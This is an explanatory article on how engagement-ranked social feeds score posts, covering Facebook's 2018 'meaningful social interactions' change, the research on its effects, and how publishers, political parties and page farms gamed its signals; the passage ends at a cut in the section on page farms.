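# Steering Engagement-Ranked Social Feeds Toward Healthier Interaction, and How Posters Game the Signals

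## How a feed turns likes, comments and shares into an order of posts

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, X (formerly Twitter), Instagram or TikTok shows a user who opens the app. Early feeds mostly showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. As people followed more accounts, they no longer had time to read every post. Instagram reported that by 2016 its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. Platforms responded by ranking posts. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which records a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reports that Instagram and Twitter switched to ranking in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. Most large platforms now order posts mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means the actions a platform can count, such as likes, comments,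 reshares, clicks and time spent viewing.

A company that ranks posts by engagement has to decide which actions count and how much weight to give each. Those decisions change what users see. They also change the reach of posters, meaning anyone who publishes to a feed, from an ordinary user to a newspaper, a political party or an automated account. Many posters then change what they publish to suit the ranking. Anyone who hopes to make social media healthier by changing the ranking has to account for both what users see and how posters respond.

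### From millions of posts to one list

X is the easiest platform to describe, because it has published much of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline to the systems that feed it. A newer description by X (2026) has the same outline:

1. The system gathers candidates, about 1,700 posts in the 2025 release. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from strangers, and models of the user's interests pick these out.
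2. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted authors, and anything too old (48 hours, in the 2025 code). A later round takes out spam and gore.
3. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it or linger over it. It also estimates the chance of negative feedback: that the user will press "not interested", or mute, block or report.
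4. A formula combines those probabilities into one score per post.
5. The system adjusts the scores for variety and sorts the posts. Without this step a favourite account could fill the top of the feed, so X marks down repeated posts by the same author. It then slots in advertisements and other modules.

Other platforms work in broadly the same way, though the details differ. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) summarizes the prediction step as looking at what people with similar tastes did when they saw similar posts. These predictions are not very accurate for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. The predictions are useful in aggregate, across millions of users and posts.

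A post's position in the feed affects how likely people are to choose it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's trending feed, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. Different people saw the same ten posts rotated into different positions, which isolated the effect of position. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Participants picked the top post in roughly 36% of viewings and a given post in the lower half in roughly 23%. Only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices, and position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. The effect of a low position is probably larger in a real feed, where many users stop scrolling long before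 the end, than in this study, where all ten posts were on one page and participants had to choose at least one.

### The score

The scoring formula is short:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Each action that enters the sum is a ranking signal, and the system multiplies the prediction for that action by a number called its weight. Suppose a feed has two posts to rank for a user, a friend's holiday photos and a neighbour's complaint about a new parking charge. A like has weight 1, a reshare has weight 3, and the company is deciding what weight to give comments.

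| Post | Chance of like | Chance of comment | Chance of reshare | Score if comment weight is 2 | Score if comment weight is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photos | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Parking complaint | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.41 |

With a comment weight of 2, the photos score 0.20 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.27 and come first. With a weight of 5, the complaint scores 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.41 and comes first. The two posts tie at a weight of 3. The user's habits and the posts are the same in both cases.

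Negative feedback is scored the same way, but with a negative weight. Suppose a report has a weight of −50, and the model predicts a 0.002 chance that the complaint will be reported and no chance that the photos will be. The complaint's score drops by 0.10 to 0.31, which puts the photos back ahead of it. The weight is so large that even a small chance of a report changes the order. Large weights on rare actions are normal in practice. Facebook's 2018 formula weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and X's 2023 formula weighted a reply 27 times as heavily.

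The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights and often revise them. Narayanan noted in a second piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the code Twitter released in 2023 did not include the weights, which changed so often that the company had to publish them separately. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to estimate the weights that would bring most users back over the long run. Experiments large and long enough to estimate them can test only a few of the possible combinations.

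The weighted sum is also only the core of the calculation, which often includes hundreds of further terms, many of them unrelated to engagement. According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), these typically include estimates of whether an item is clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. Saying that a platform "ranks by engagement" is therefore a simplification, but a fair one when discussing most effects of the choice of signals.

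### What a like or a comment fails to measure

A company may want advertising revenue, users who are still active next year, and perhaps even conversations that people value, but it can't observe any of these when it chooses the next post for a user. It can record taps on every post within seconds, so it uses them as proxies, which are measurable signals that stand in for what it wants. For example, the number of comments is a proxy for the value of a conversation.

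Proxies tend to fail in the way described by Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The number of comments may track good conversation fairly well while nobody is trying to collect them. Once comments bring reach, posters look for ways to get them, many of which involve no good conversation, and the number becomes a less reliable sign of it. For example, before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and thumbnails designed to draw clicks, including sexualised images, spread across the site. YouTube then added watch time to the measure. Clicks fell at first, but more users kept coming back in the long run.

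A signal can mislead even before posters respond to it, because users act on impulse. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between how people use social media in the moment and how they later wish they had used it. When someone replies angrily to a stranger, a model that predicts another angry reply may well be right, but it is a mistake to treat the reply as a request for more. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about their basic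 values and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with.

Posters can also write posts to draw likes, comments, shares or clicks for their own sake, a practice called engagement bait. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan notes an unusually clear example: some advertisers have learned to use pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. So few people click on any advertisement that the system counts one as a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, and it does not record the disgust of the other 999. Engagement bait that works by making people angry is called rage bait. Because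 it combines the poster's calculation with the user's impulse, it is hard to tell from the data alone whether someone provoked a furious thread on purpose.

The action may also be fake. An operator with a few hundred automated accounts can like and reshare a post that no person has enjoyed. Negative feedback can be abused in the same way, because a group that dislikes someone can agree to report or block that person at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues say that users often use such controls strategically, to change what other people see. Some platforms limit how much these signals count, and some have explored trust scores for individual users to help spot coordinated groups.

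Gaming means changing posts or behaviour to raise a ranking score without providing what the signal was meant to measure. It includes both baiting real people into an action and faking the action, which need different remedies because catching fake accounts doesn't stop bait that real people fall for. Neither remedy helps when users sincerely react most to the posts they like least. To address that, a platform has to change the signal itself, for instance by asking people whether a post was worth their time.

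### What researchers mean by "healthier"

Researchers have used several tests to judge which signals are better for ranking posts. The most direct is whether there is less hostility in what people see and write, which researchers usually measure with software that scores text for insults, threats and similar language. Hostility is different from disagreement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, treat political conflict as a normal part of democracy and aim to make it constructive rather than remove it.

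Another test is affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", a survey question that asks people to rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). They then subtract one rating from the other, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. Stray and colleagues estimate that the average gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades.

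Surveys also measure the experiences users report. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, asked users whether they had met bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the previous seven days. Ranking changes can affect answers to narrow questions like these, but they rarely affect general well-being, the broadest measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that typical effects on well-being and polarisation are below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). For example, when Instagram hid like counts in an internal study, reports of feeling worse by comparison with others fell by 2% and well-being did not change.

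These measures can conflict. Stray and colleagues tried five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months. Pooled together, the rankings slightly reduced affective polarisation but also slightly worsened people's reported experience of the platforms, so whether those participants had a healthier feed depends on which measure one cares about more. The researchers don't know why the experience worsened, though they suggest that news, and posts that contradict one's preconceptions, can be unpleasant to read.

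### What a small test leaves out

Platforms normally judge a ranking change with a randomised test (an A/B test). They give the new ranking to a random share of users, typically for a week or two, and compare them with everyone else before deciding whether to launch. This is a good way to learn how viewers react to a different selection of existing posts, but not how posters will respond to the change.

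If a company tests a new ranking on 1% of users, a page with 100,000 followers will have about 1,000 of them in the test. Even if the page loses half its reach among those followers, its total reach falls by only 0.5%, which its owner won't notice amid normal weekly variation. The owner therefore keeps posting as before, and the people in the test see posts written for the old ranking. When the company launches the change for everyone, the page loses half its reach, and its owner has a strong reason to find out what the new ranking favours and post that. By then, the company has already used the test results to justify the launch.

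Running the test for longer does not fix this, because posters' incentives don't change while most users remain on the old ranking. Once posters do adapt, or a change affects public life more widely, both groups of users are affected, so comparing them can show no difference. Randomising posters instead of viewers is possible but awkward. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the platform must rank the two groups' posts with different models and then merge them into a single list for each viewer. *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* (2019) also calls the indirect effects on creators hard to measure in an online test.

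Academic experiments have the same limitation. Stray and colleagues changed feeds through a browser extension, and they acknowledge that their design cannot show what would happen if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone. They expect the benefits would grow, because journalists and politicians would write more constructively if constructive posts reached more people. That may be right, but it assumes that posters would write constructive posts rather than posts the software merely scores as constructive. An extension on a few thousand computers cannot test this assumption, because it gives posters no reason to do either.

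## Facebook's 2018 change to reward comments and reshares

In January 2018 Facebook rebuilt the ranking of its News Feed around a points-based measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. The new ranking favoured posts likely to draw comments, emoji reactions and reshares. Outsiders know its design in unusual detail because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress in 2021. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) lists dozens of them, from technical notes to arguments among staff. The documents are good evidence of what Facebook chose to measure and what its researchers thought had gone wrong, but weaker evidence of how much the new ranking contributed to those problems.

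### Why Facebook changed the feed

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced the change on 11 January 2018. According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), the feed would give priority to what friends and family shared and show less from publishers and brands. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018), Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, described the aim as more connection with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

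Facebook publicly justified the change on grounds of well-being. *Hard Questions* (2017), a company post from the month before, had linked people's health and happiness to the strength of their relationships. Zuckerberg cited research in which passive watching, especially of video, was worse for people than interacting with others. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more.

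Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends* quotes Mosseri explaining that Facebook would predict which posts people wanted to discuss with their friends and rank those higher. His examples included a friend seeking advice and a news article or video that prompted discussion, so a publisher's post could also do well if enough people argued about it.

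Facebook also had a business reason for the change, which it publicised less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation included in the congressional record, Hagey and Horwitz found that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, the staff's term for what ordinary people write or photograph themselves, had been declining for years. A shareholder lawsuit, Ohio Public Employees Retirement System's *Lead Plaintiffs’ Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022), cites press reports that users posted a third less in 2016 than in 2015. Facebook's teams never established the cause of the declines, but they suspected that professional content, especially video, was part of the problem. They feared that people would eventually leave.

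The two motives are compatible. If friends comment more, people may feel better about using Facebook and post more. But a formula can serve both only while the number of comments remains a good proxy for interactions people value.

### How Facebook set the points

Facebook chose the new goal in November 2017 and had a first version of the measure by the end of December. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes an internal note of 21 December in which staff asked how to set the weights rigorously in little more than a month.

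Facebook began by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about what kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

Staff also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes and others a few extra comments. They used the results to predict how many more original posts a person would write after each kind of feedback. The weight on a comment therefore partly reflected how well comments got people to post again. Haugen described the same logic in Senate testimony transcribed by CNN (2021), saying that Facebook shows people posts they will react to because those reactions encourage their friends to produce more. These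 experiments are good evidence about what makes people post, but they did not test the quality of the resulting conversations.

Hagey and Horwitz and Metz both report the points for the first half of 2018, and they disagree on one item:

| Interaction | Hagey and Horwitz | Metz |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 30 | 15 |
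| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz also list a reply to an invitation at 5 points, so the disagreement may come from how each account labels responses to events. The disagreement doesn't affect ordinary posts. The distinction between the two kinds of reshare matters more, because the often-quoted ratio of 30 to 1 between a reshare and a like holds only for a "significant" reshare. A bare reshare earned 5 points.

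"Significant" meant at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for reshares and messages, a photo or video. The rule measures effort, which people also put into quarrels. "You people make me sick" earns the full 30 points, while "So happy for you" is too short to count.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number that reflected how close the two people were. Metz gives 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This multiplier served the stated aim more directly than any other part of the design. In his reconstruction for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan points out that a system built only to predict engagement would not need the multiplier, because it could learn from each user's behaviour whether that user preferred friends or brands. He reads it as a deliberate attempt to favour friends and family, even if that reduced short-term engagement.

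Facebook added up these points over past interactions to show managers how the News Feed was doing. According to Narayanan, it also used the points in ranking, as the weights in the usual sum of predictions, and then adjusted that sum for closeness.

Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told Metz that the research behind the points looked limited, since the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. That criticism seems right. For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. Respondents described the meaningful ones as having an emotional, informational or practical impact, which a word count can't detect.

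Facebook says it ran three tests of MSI at different strengths before launch, each on a subset of users. Tests of this kind cannot show how publishers would respond.

### Scoring a family photo and a quarrel

Suppose that Facebook can show a user either a cousin's photo of a new baby or a news story about a school banning a book. For every 100 people who see each post, the model predicts these interactions:

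| Interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | News story: number | News story: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 6 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Bare reshare | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 8 | 240 |
| Significant reshare | 30 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 60 |
| Total | | 28 | 110 | 22 | 344 |

The photo draws more interactions, but the story scores three times as many points, mostly from its eight comments. The six emoji reactions are hearts on the photo and angry faces on the story, and they earn the same 30 points, because Facebook at first gave every emoji equal weight. (It later cut the angry one to zero.)

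Which post ranks first can depend on how close the commenters are to one another. Assume that the multiplier for friends and family is 1. If the people arguing about the story are all strangers to one another, its score falls to 344 × 0.3 = 103, and the photo ranks first. If they belong to the same group, the story scores 172 and ranks first. If a friend has reshared the story and the argument is among that friend's friends, it keeps all 344 points. The multiplier therefore did not reduce the score of a quarrel that a friend had brought into the feed. Even among strangers, one significant comment was worth nine points, nearly twice as much as a heart from a friend.

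### Downstream MSI

Facebook's ranking also used a prediction of the comments and reshares that a post would collect from other users as it passed along a chain of reshares. Staff called this prediction downstream MSI. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a high prediction made the post more likely to appear in a user's feed.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Dividing the totals above by 100 gives the expected points from one viewer, which are 1.10 for the photo and 1.03 for the news story if strangers are doing the arguing. Four in every 100 viewers reshare the story. If each reshare leads to another 50 points of interaction among people further along the chain of reshares, the expected downstream value of showing the story to one more person is 0.04 × 50 = 2.00 points, which raises its score to 3.03. Nobody reshares the photo, so it stays at 1.10. The story now ranks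 well above the photo, although this viewer's own interest in it hasn't changed.

A post keeps spreading only if some of the people who see it care enough to reshare it. Few people outside the family care enough to reshare a baby photo. A provocative story can spread further because supporters reshare it to agree and opponents reshare it to object, and the prediction of reshares counts both. As it spreads, fewer of its viewers know or follow the original poster, so they have less information for judging whether it is true.

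Facebook's tests support at least part of this account. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked plan for a larger test, describes the effect on misinformation as proven. It proposes removing downstream MSI for all content in most of the countries staff considered at highest risk of violence, excluding the United States. The one-month test would compare this with slowing fast-moving reshares and with demoting reshares far along a chain, with 3% of users spread across the three treatments and 1% in a control group. Staff claimed proven effects on both misinformation and inflammatory content for the other two treatments, but only on misinformation for removing downstream MSI. The tests are therefore better evidence that downstream MSI spread falsehoods than that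 it spread anger.

### What users then saw

In tests in August 2018, Facebook found that MSI had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Published accounts conflict on how the time people spent on Facebook changed. Hagey and Horwitz report that it declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz cites a November 2019 note in which staff recorded that users spent more time looking at their News Feeds during 2018. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook, but neither account has enough detail to confirm this. The results also varied by country. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the daily number of Android users in India, and by the end of September they had chosen 11 countries for a mix of MSI and more video.

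The internal evidence on quality is mixed but mostly unfavourable. Posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said they thought their feeds had got worse. Company researchers also wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". Reshares may well have been worse than other posts before 2018 too, but if so, giving them more room would have made the feed worse even if nobody changed what they posted.

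In a November 2018 memo, a Facebook researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The same pattern appeared across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and a shocking story could cause both the clicks and the negative comments. BuzzFeed's chief executive and several European political parties also complained about what the ranking rewarded.

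Nieman Lab's *Two months post News Feed tweak real news is not drowning* (2018) reported measurements by NewsWhip, an outside company that tracks engagement with publishers' posts. Two months after the announcement, comments made up 11% of the engagement on a top Facebook post, up from 3.36% in January 2016. The share had also risen temporarily around Donald Trump's inauguration in early 2017, but the timing of the later increase and the type of engagement both fit a ranking that had just begun to reward comments. Facebook had also said it would cut news from about 5% of the feed to 4%.

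*The state of Facebook publishing in 2019* (Nicholson, 2019) found that a year after the change, total engagement with web content was at least 50% higher in the first ten weeks of 2019 than in the same weeks of 2018, with about the same number of posts. Much of that increase was recovery from a poor 2018. Compared with 2017, engagement was up only about 10%, according to Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook’s big algorithm change has spurred an angry* (2019).

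Of the top 100 stories, 36 were about politics, 17 were soft or viral news, and 11 were about deaths. TheWrap's *Fox News, Ben Shapiro’s Daily Wire Dominate Facebook’s Most Popular Stories* (2019) reported that Fox News led all publishers with about 147 million interactions, followed by NBC News with 128 million. The most-shared story was a 121-word item about a sex offender near Waco, Texas. Its headline included the phrase "In Our Area" without naming the area, and Nieman Lab suspected that many people shared it because they thought it was about their own area.

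Commentators paid a lot of attention to "angry" being the most common emoji reaction to political stories, but this was not typical of Facebook as a whole. NewsWhip's next report, which Nieman Lab also covered, found that angry faces made up less than 1% of reactions to the top 10,000 posts in the second quarter of 2019. The anger was concentrated in politics, which is also where Facebook's researchers had found problems.

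### Measurements from outside the company

NewsWhip counted engagement, which the ranking was built to increase, but not views. *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, used view counts from Meta for 130,448 widely circulated links in the United States to estimate how many additional views went with each additional share in each quarter. The figure was 70.8 in the last quarter of 2017, just before the change, and 70.1 in the second quarter of 2019. If MSI had permanently increased the reach that a share brought, the second number should have been higher. However, the study was not designed to isolate the 2018 change, and the mix of links varied over time.

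They also found that among links with the same number of shares and clicks and equally reputable sources, those with more partisan audiences got fewer views. An audience one standard deviation more partisan was associated with about 2.3 million fewer views, when the average link had 15.3 million. Ranking publishers by interactions therefore exaggerates how many people saw the most partisan news.

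For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) sampled a tenth of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed and collected 193 million posts published there from 2012 to 2023. They used a statistical model trained on the years before each ranking change to predict the political share of posts without the change. In the year after January 2018, the actual share was 15.5% higher than predicted, and over four years it was 22.1% higher. These increases are relative. Political posts averaged about 18% of the total, so the first-year rise was under three percentage points.

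The number of political posts hardly changed, so the number of other posts must have fallen. Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook filtered out non-political posts that drew little engagement. That explanation doesn't fit their data well, because the data cover what pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook showed it to anyone. A more natural reading is that pages about hobbies or entertainment lost reach and posted less, which would mean the drop reflects posters responding to the ranking. Even that is uncertain, because a before-and-after model can't separate the effect of MSI from that of the 2018 midterm or 2020 presidential election. Using the same method, the study attributes a 9.1% rise after four years to an earlier ranking change, from June 2016, although MSI was in force for more than half of that period.

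A comparison with another platform is more persuasive. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022), also peer-reviewed, tracked more than a thousand local party pages in the United States. In late 2018 engagement with Republican pages jumped relative to Democratic ones. In the first half of 2019 people shared the Republican pages' posts 1,684,586 times, twice the Democratic figure, although the Democrats had posted more (Miami University, *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, 2022). There was no such jump on Twitter, which makes a general surge of Republican enthusiasm a less likely explanation.

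But the jump came months after the January announcement, during the midterm season. Kevin Reuning and colleagues say only that the ranking may have been responsible. In a post quoted in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Reuning wrote that nobody can establish the cause without access to the algorithm. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024), which followed engagement with news links over several years, similarly concludes that separating the effect of the weights would take more detailed data than Facebook has released.

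### Facebook's defence

When the Wall Street Journal published its investigation in September 2021, Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before social media. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes a spokesperson's statement as saying, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." The company added that research still showed that engaging with friends and family was better for well-being than the alternative. It told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", since likes, comments and shares had counted before. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people would find ways to exploit any ranking, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

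The point about history is correct, but it rebuts a broader claim than the one Facebook's own researchers had made, which was that the ranking was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news. The point about well-being is weaker than it sounds because, while conversation with friends may well be good for people, the formula also rewarded arguments with strangers, at 30% of the full rate. As for the "sea change", Facebook may have counted the same actions before, but the weights were new.

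Facebook has a stronger case when it disputes how much MSI changed overall. Its experiments support the claims that MSI increased interaction and that downstream MSI helped false content spread. But the claim that MSI made discussion on Facebook angrier rests on user surveys, staff analyses, posters' own accounts and comparisons over time. Those sources mostly agree, which is some evidence for the claim, but politics was angry in 2018 anyway. In Spain, for example, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the Catalan independence crisis of autumn 2017, before MSI existed.

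A better test would compare users on the new ranking with a random group that Facebook kept on the old one. Facebook seems to have had such a group, because Cameron and colleagues list a document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". Their article does not give the results. Even this comparison would miss any effect that came from posters changing what they wrote.

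## How publishers, parties and page farms exploited Facebook's signals

Posters were writing for Facebook's ranking long before MSI. In the early 2010s, clicks helped a link rank higher, so publishers wrote clickbait, headlines that withheld the one fact readers wanted to know. Posters could use this technique without any interest in the subject. DiResta and Goldstein (2024), in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, recall that in 2016 Macedonian teenagers used eye-catching fake news to draw Facebook users to outside websites, where the teenagers earned money from Google advertisements.

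A platform can detect clickbait by measuring how soon readers come back after clicking, since those who feel cheated return quickly. From 2014, Facebook demoted links that people clicked on and soon abandoned. Likes and comments can't be checked this way, because the user does nothing afterwards that would reveal disappointment. Many posters who wanted likes simply asked for them.

### The rule against engagement bait

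In December 2017 Facebook began demoting posts that beg for a reaction, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" (Silverman and Huang, *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, 2017). SiliconANGLE's *Facebook demotes spammy posts begging for likes and comments* (2017) reports that the company announced the rule on 18 December and divided bait into five kinds: requests to vote by choosing an emoji, tag a friend, react, comment or share. The timing made sense, because that same week Facebook's staff were working out how many points a comment should earn under MSI.

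To enforce the rule, Facebook's teams sorted hundreds of thousands of posts by type and used them to train a machine-learning model. When the model classifies a new post as bait, Facebook shows it to fewer people. Pages that repeatedly use bait face a further, stricter penalty, which Facebook phased in over several weeks to give publishers time to change their habits.

Bait is hard to identify because honest posters also ask for things. Silverman and Huang exempted appeals about missing children, fundraising for a cause and requests for advice or travel tips. "Please share" can appear in both a missing-child appeal and a fake prize draw, so the model has to use the rest of the post to tell them apart. A model strict enough to catch bait that resembles an appeal would also demote some real appeals.

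The rule was also limited at first to posts in English. Facebook extended it to Spanish, Arabic and several other languages by April 2018 and to Polish in June. It expanded the rule to cover bait in comments that November and bait spoken aloud in videos in January 2019.

Even a perfect model of this kind would miss posts that provoke reactions without asking for them, such as insults. After MSI raised the value of comments, posters who could no longer ask for them had good reason to start arguments.

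### Jonah Peretti's email

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral. His example, Hagey and Horwitz report, was a BuzzFeed piece called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with one another about race.

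None of this broke the rule on engagement bait, because the headline contained no request for engagement. Hostile comments also earned the same MSI points as friendly ones. If all 16,000 comments were long enough to count as "significant", they earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before the adjustment for closeness.

Peretti wrote that news videos and articles about self-care or animals were struggling by comparison. He also listed junk science, very disturbing news and gross images among the content that did well. He said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

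BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in saying so. It had built its business on Facebook's earlier rankings, and its traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. But it is not clear that divisive publishers did well out of the change. Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% of its traffic, while ABC News lost 12%. Facebook was showing less from publishers overall, so a publisher could lose traffic even if its angriest posts outperformed its others. Peretti was complaining about the advantage those posts had. His email is good evidence of the pressure his staff felt, but it does not show how far BuzzFeed's output changed.

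*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* gives a more general reason to expect the pressure he described. It found that comments on news follow a strong U shape, with links at both ends of the political spectrum drawing more comments than links in the middle. Giving comments more weight in the ranking therefore boosts links at both ends, even if the company doesn't intend to favour either. Publishers near the middle can accept less reach or move towards one of the ends.

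### What political parties told Facebook

Politicians made similar complaints to Facebook's researchers, two of whom wrote an internal report in April 2019 after a research trip to the European Union. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and blamed Facebook's change to the ranking. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "ultimately 'you use what works'". Some European parties said they had even changed their policy positions to suit the platform. The researchers had heard much the same complaints from Taiwan and India.

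A Washington Post investigation carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) followed up on the Polish complaints. Anna Sikora, who ran social media for the left-wing party Razem, said that quoting a stupid remark by an opponent reached many people, while other posts rarely reached anyone beyond the party's existing supporters. Razem had tried short videos and posting in groups, with little success.

More extreme parties complained less about the ranking. According to Polskie Radio, a Facebook employee reported that extremist parties in several countries welcomed how it rewarded their provocations. In Poland, the far-right Confederation had 664,000 followers, more than any other party, though it held only 11 seats in parliament. Its head of social media called the ranking a "hate algorithm" but added that it was "not the worst thing". Confederation's supporters were younger and more active online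 than most, so the party might have done well under many rankings.

### Did party posts become more negative?

The parties that complained had something to gain, since a party that has decided to run a nasty campaign may find it convenient to blame an algorithm. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, compared the complaints with data on posts by Poland's main parties. He found that widely shared posts were more often negative after 2018, whereas a mixture had done well before, which fits what the parties said about the incentive.

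The parties' own posts fit this account less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appears to have turned negative when it lost power in 2015, well before MSI. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Facebook's report did not name the party with the 80% figure, so it may have been neither of these. Batorski also covered only official pages, so the study would miss attacks that a party can leave to sympathetic pages. Law and Justice's attacks on what it called LGBT "ideology" appeared outside the pages Batorski covered.

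The wider European evidence points to a modest shift toward negative posts. In the two weeks before the 2014 European Parliament elections, 4.7% of Facebook posts by parties in twelve countries tried to stir up fear, anger or similar feelings. The share rose to 8% in 2019. Attacks on opponents rose from about 5% of posts to about 7%. Conservative parties changed the most. In 2014 they were hardly more negative than centrist parties, but by 2019 the odds that one of their posts attacked an opponent were about four times as high.

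In 2014, attacks drew no detectably more shares or comments than other posts, but in 2019 they drew roughly 26% more shares and 29% more comments, after allowing for differences such as the party's following and the length of the post. Baranowski, Ceron and colleagues (2022) hand-coded 8,153 party posts from the 2019 campaign and likewise found that positive and neutral posts outnumbered negative ones, but the negative ones attracted more shares.

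These figures are far from 80%. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because a social media team might call any critical post negative. But most European parties plainly did not switch to posting mostly attacks. Comparing two elections five years apart also cannot isolate the effect of MSI, because the 2015 refugee crisis and the growth of populist parties came between them. There is fairly strong evidence that parties saw a reward for negativity, but much weaker evidence on how many changed their posts because of it.

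### Page farms

A page farm is a business that runs many Facebook pages at once, usually under names that hide who owns them, and earns money from the traffic. It has much less to lose than publishers and parties, which have reputations to protect.

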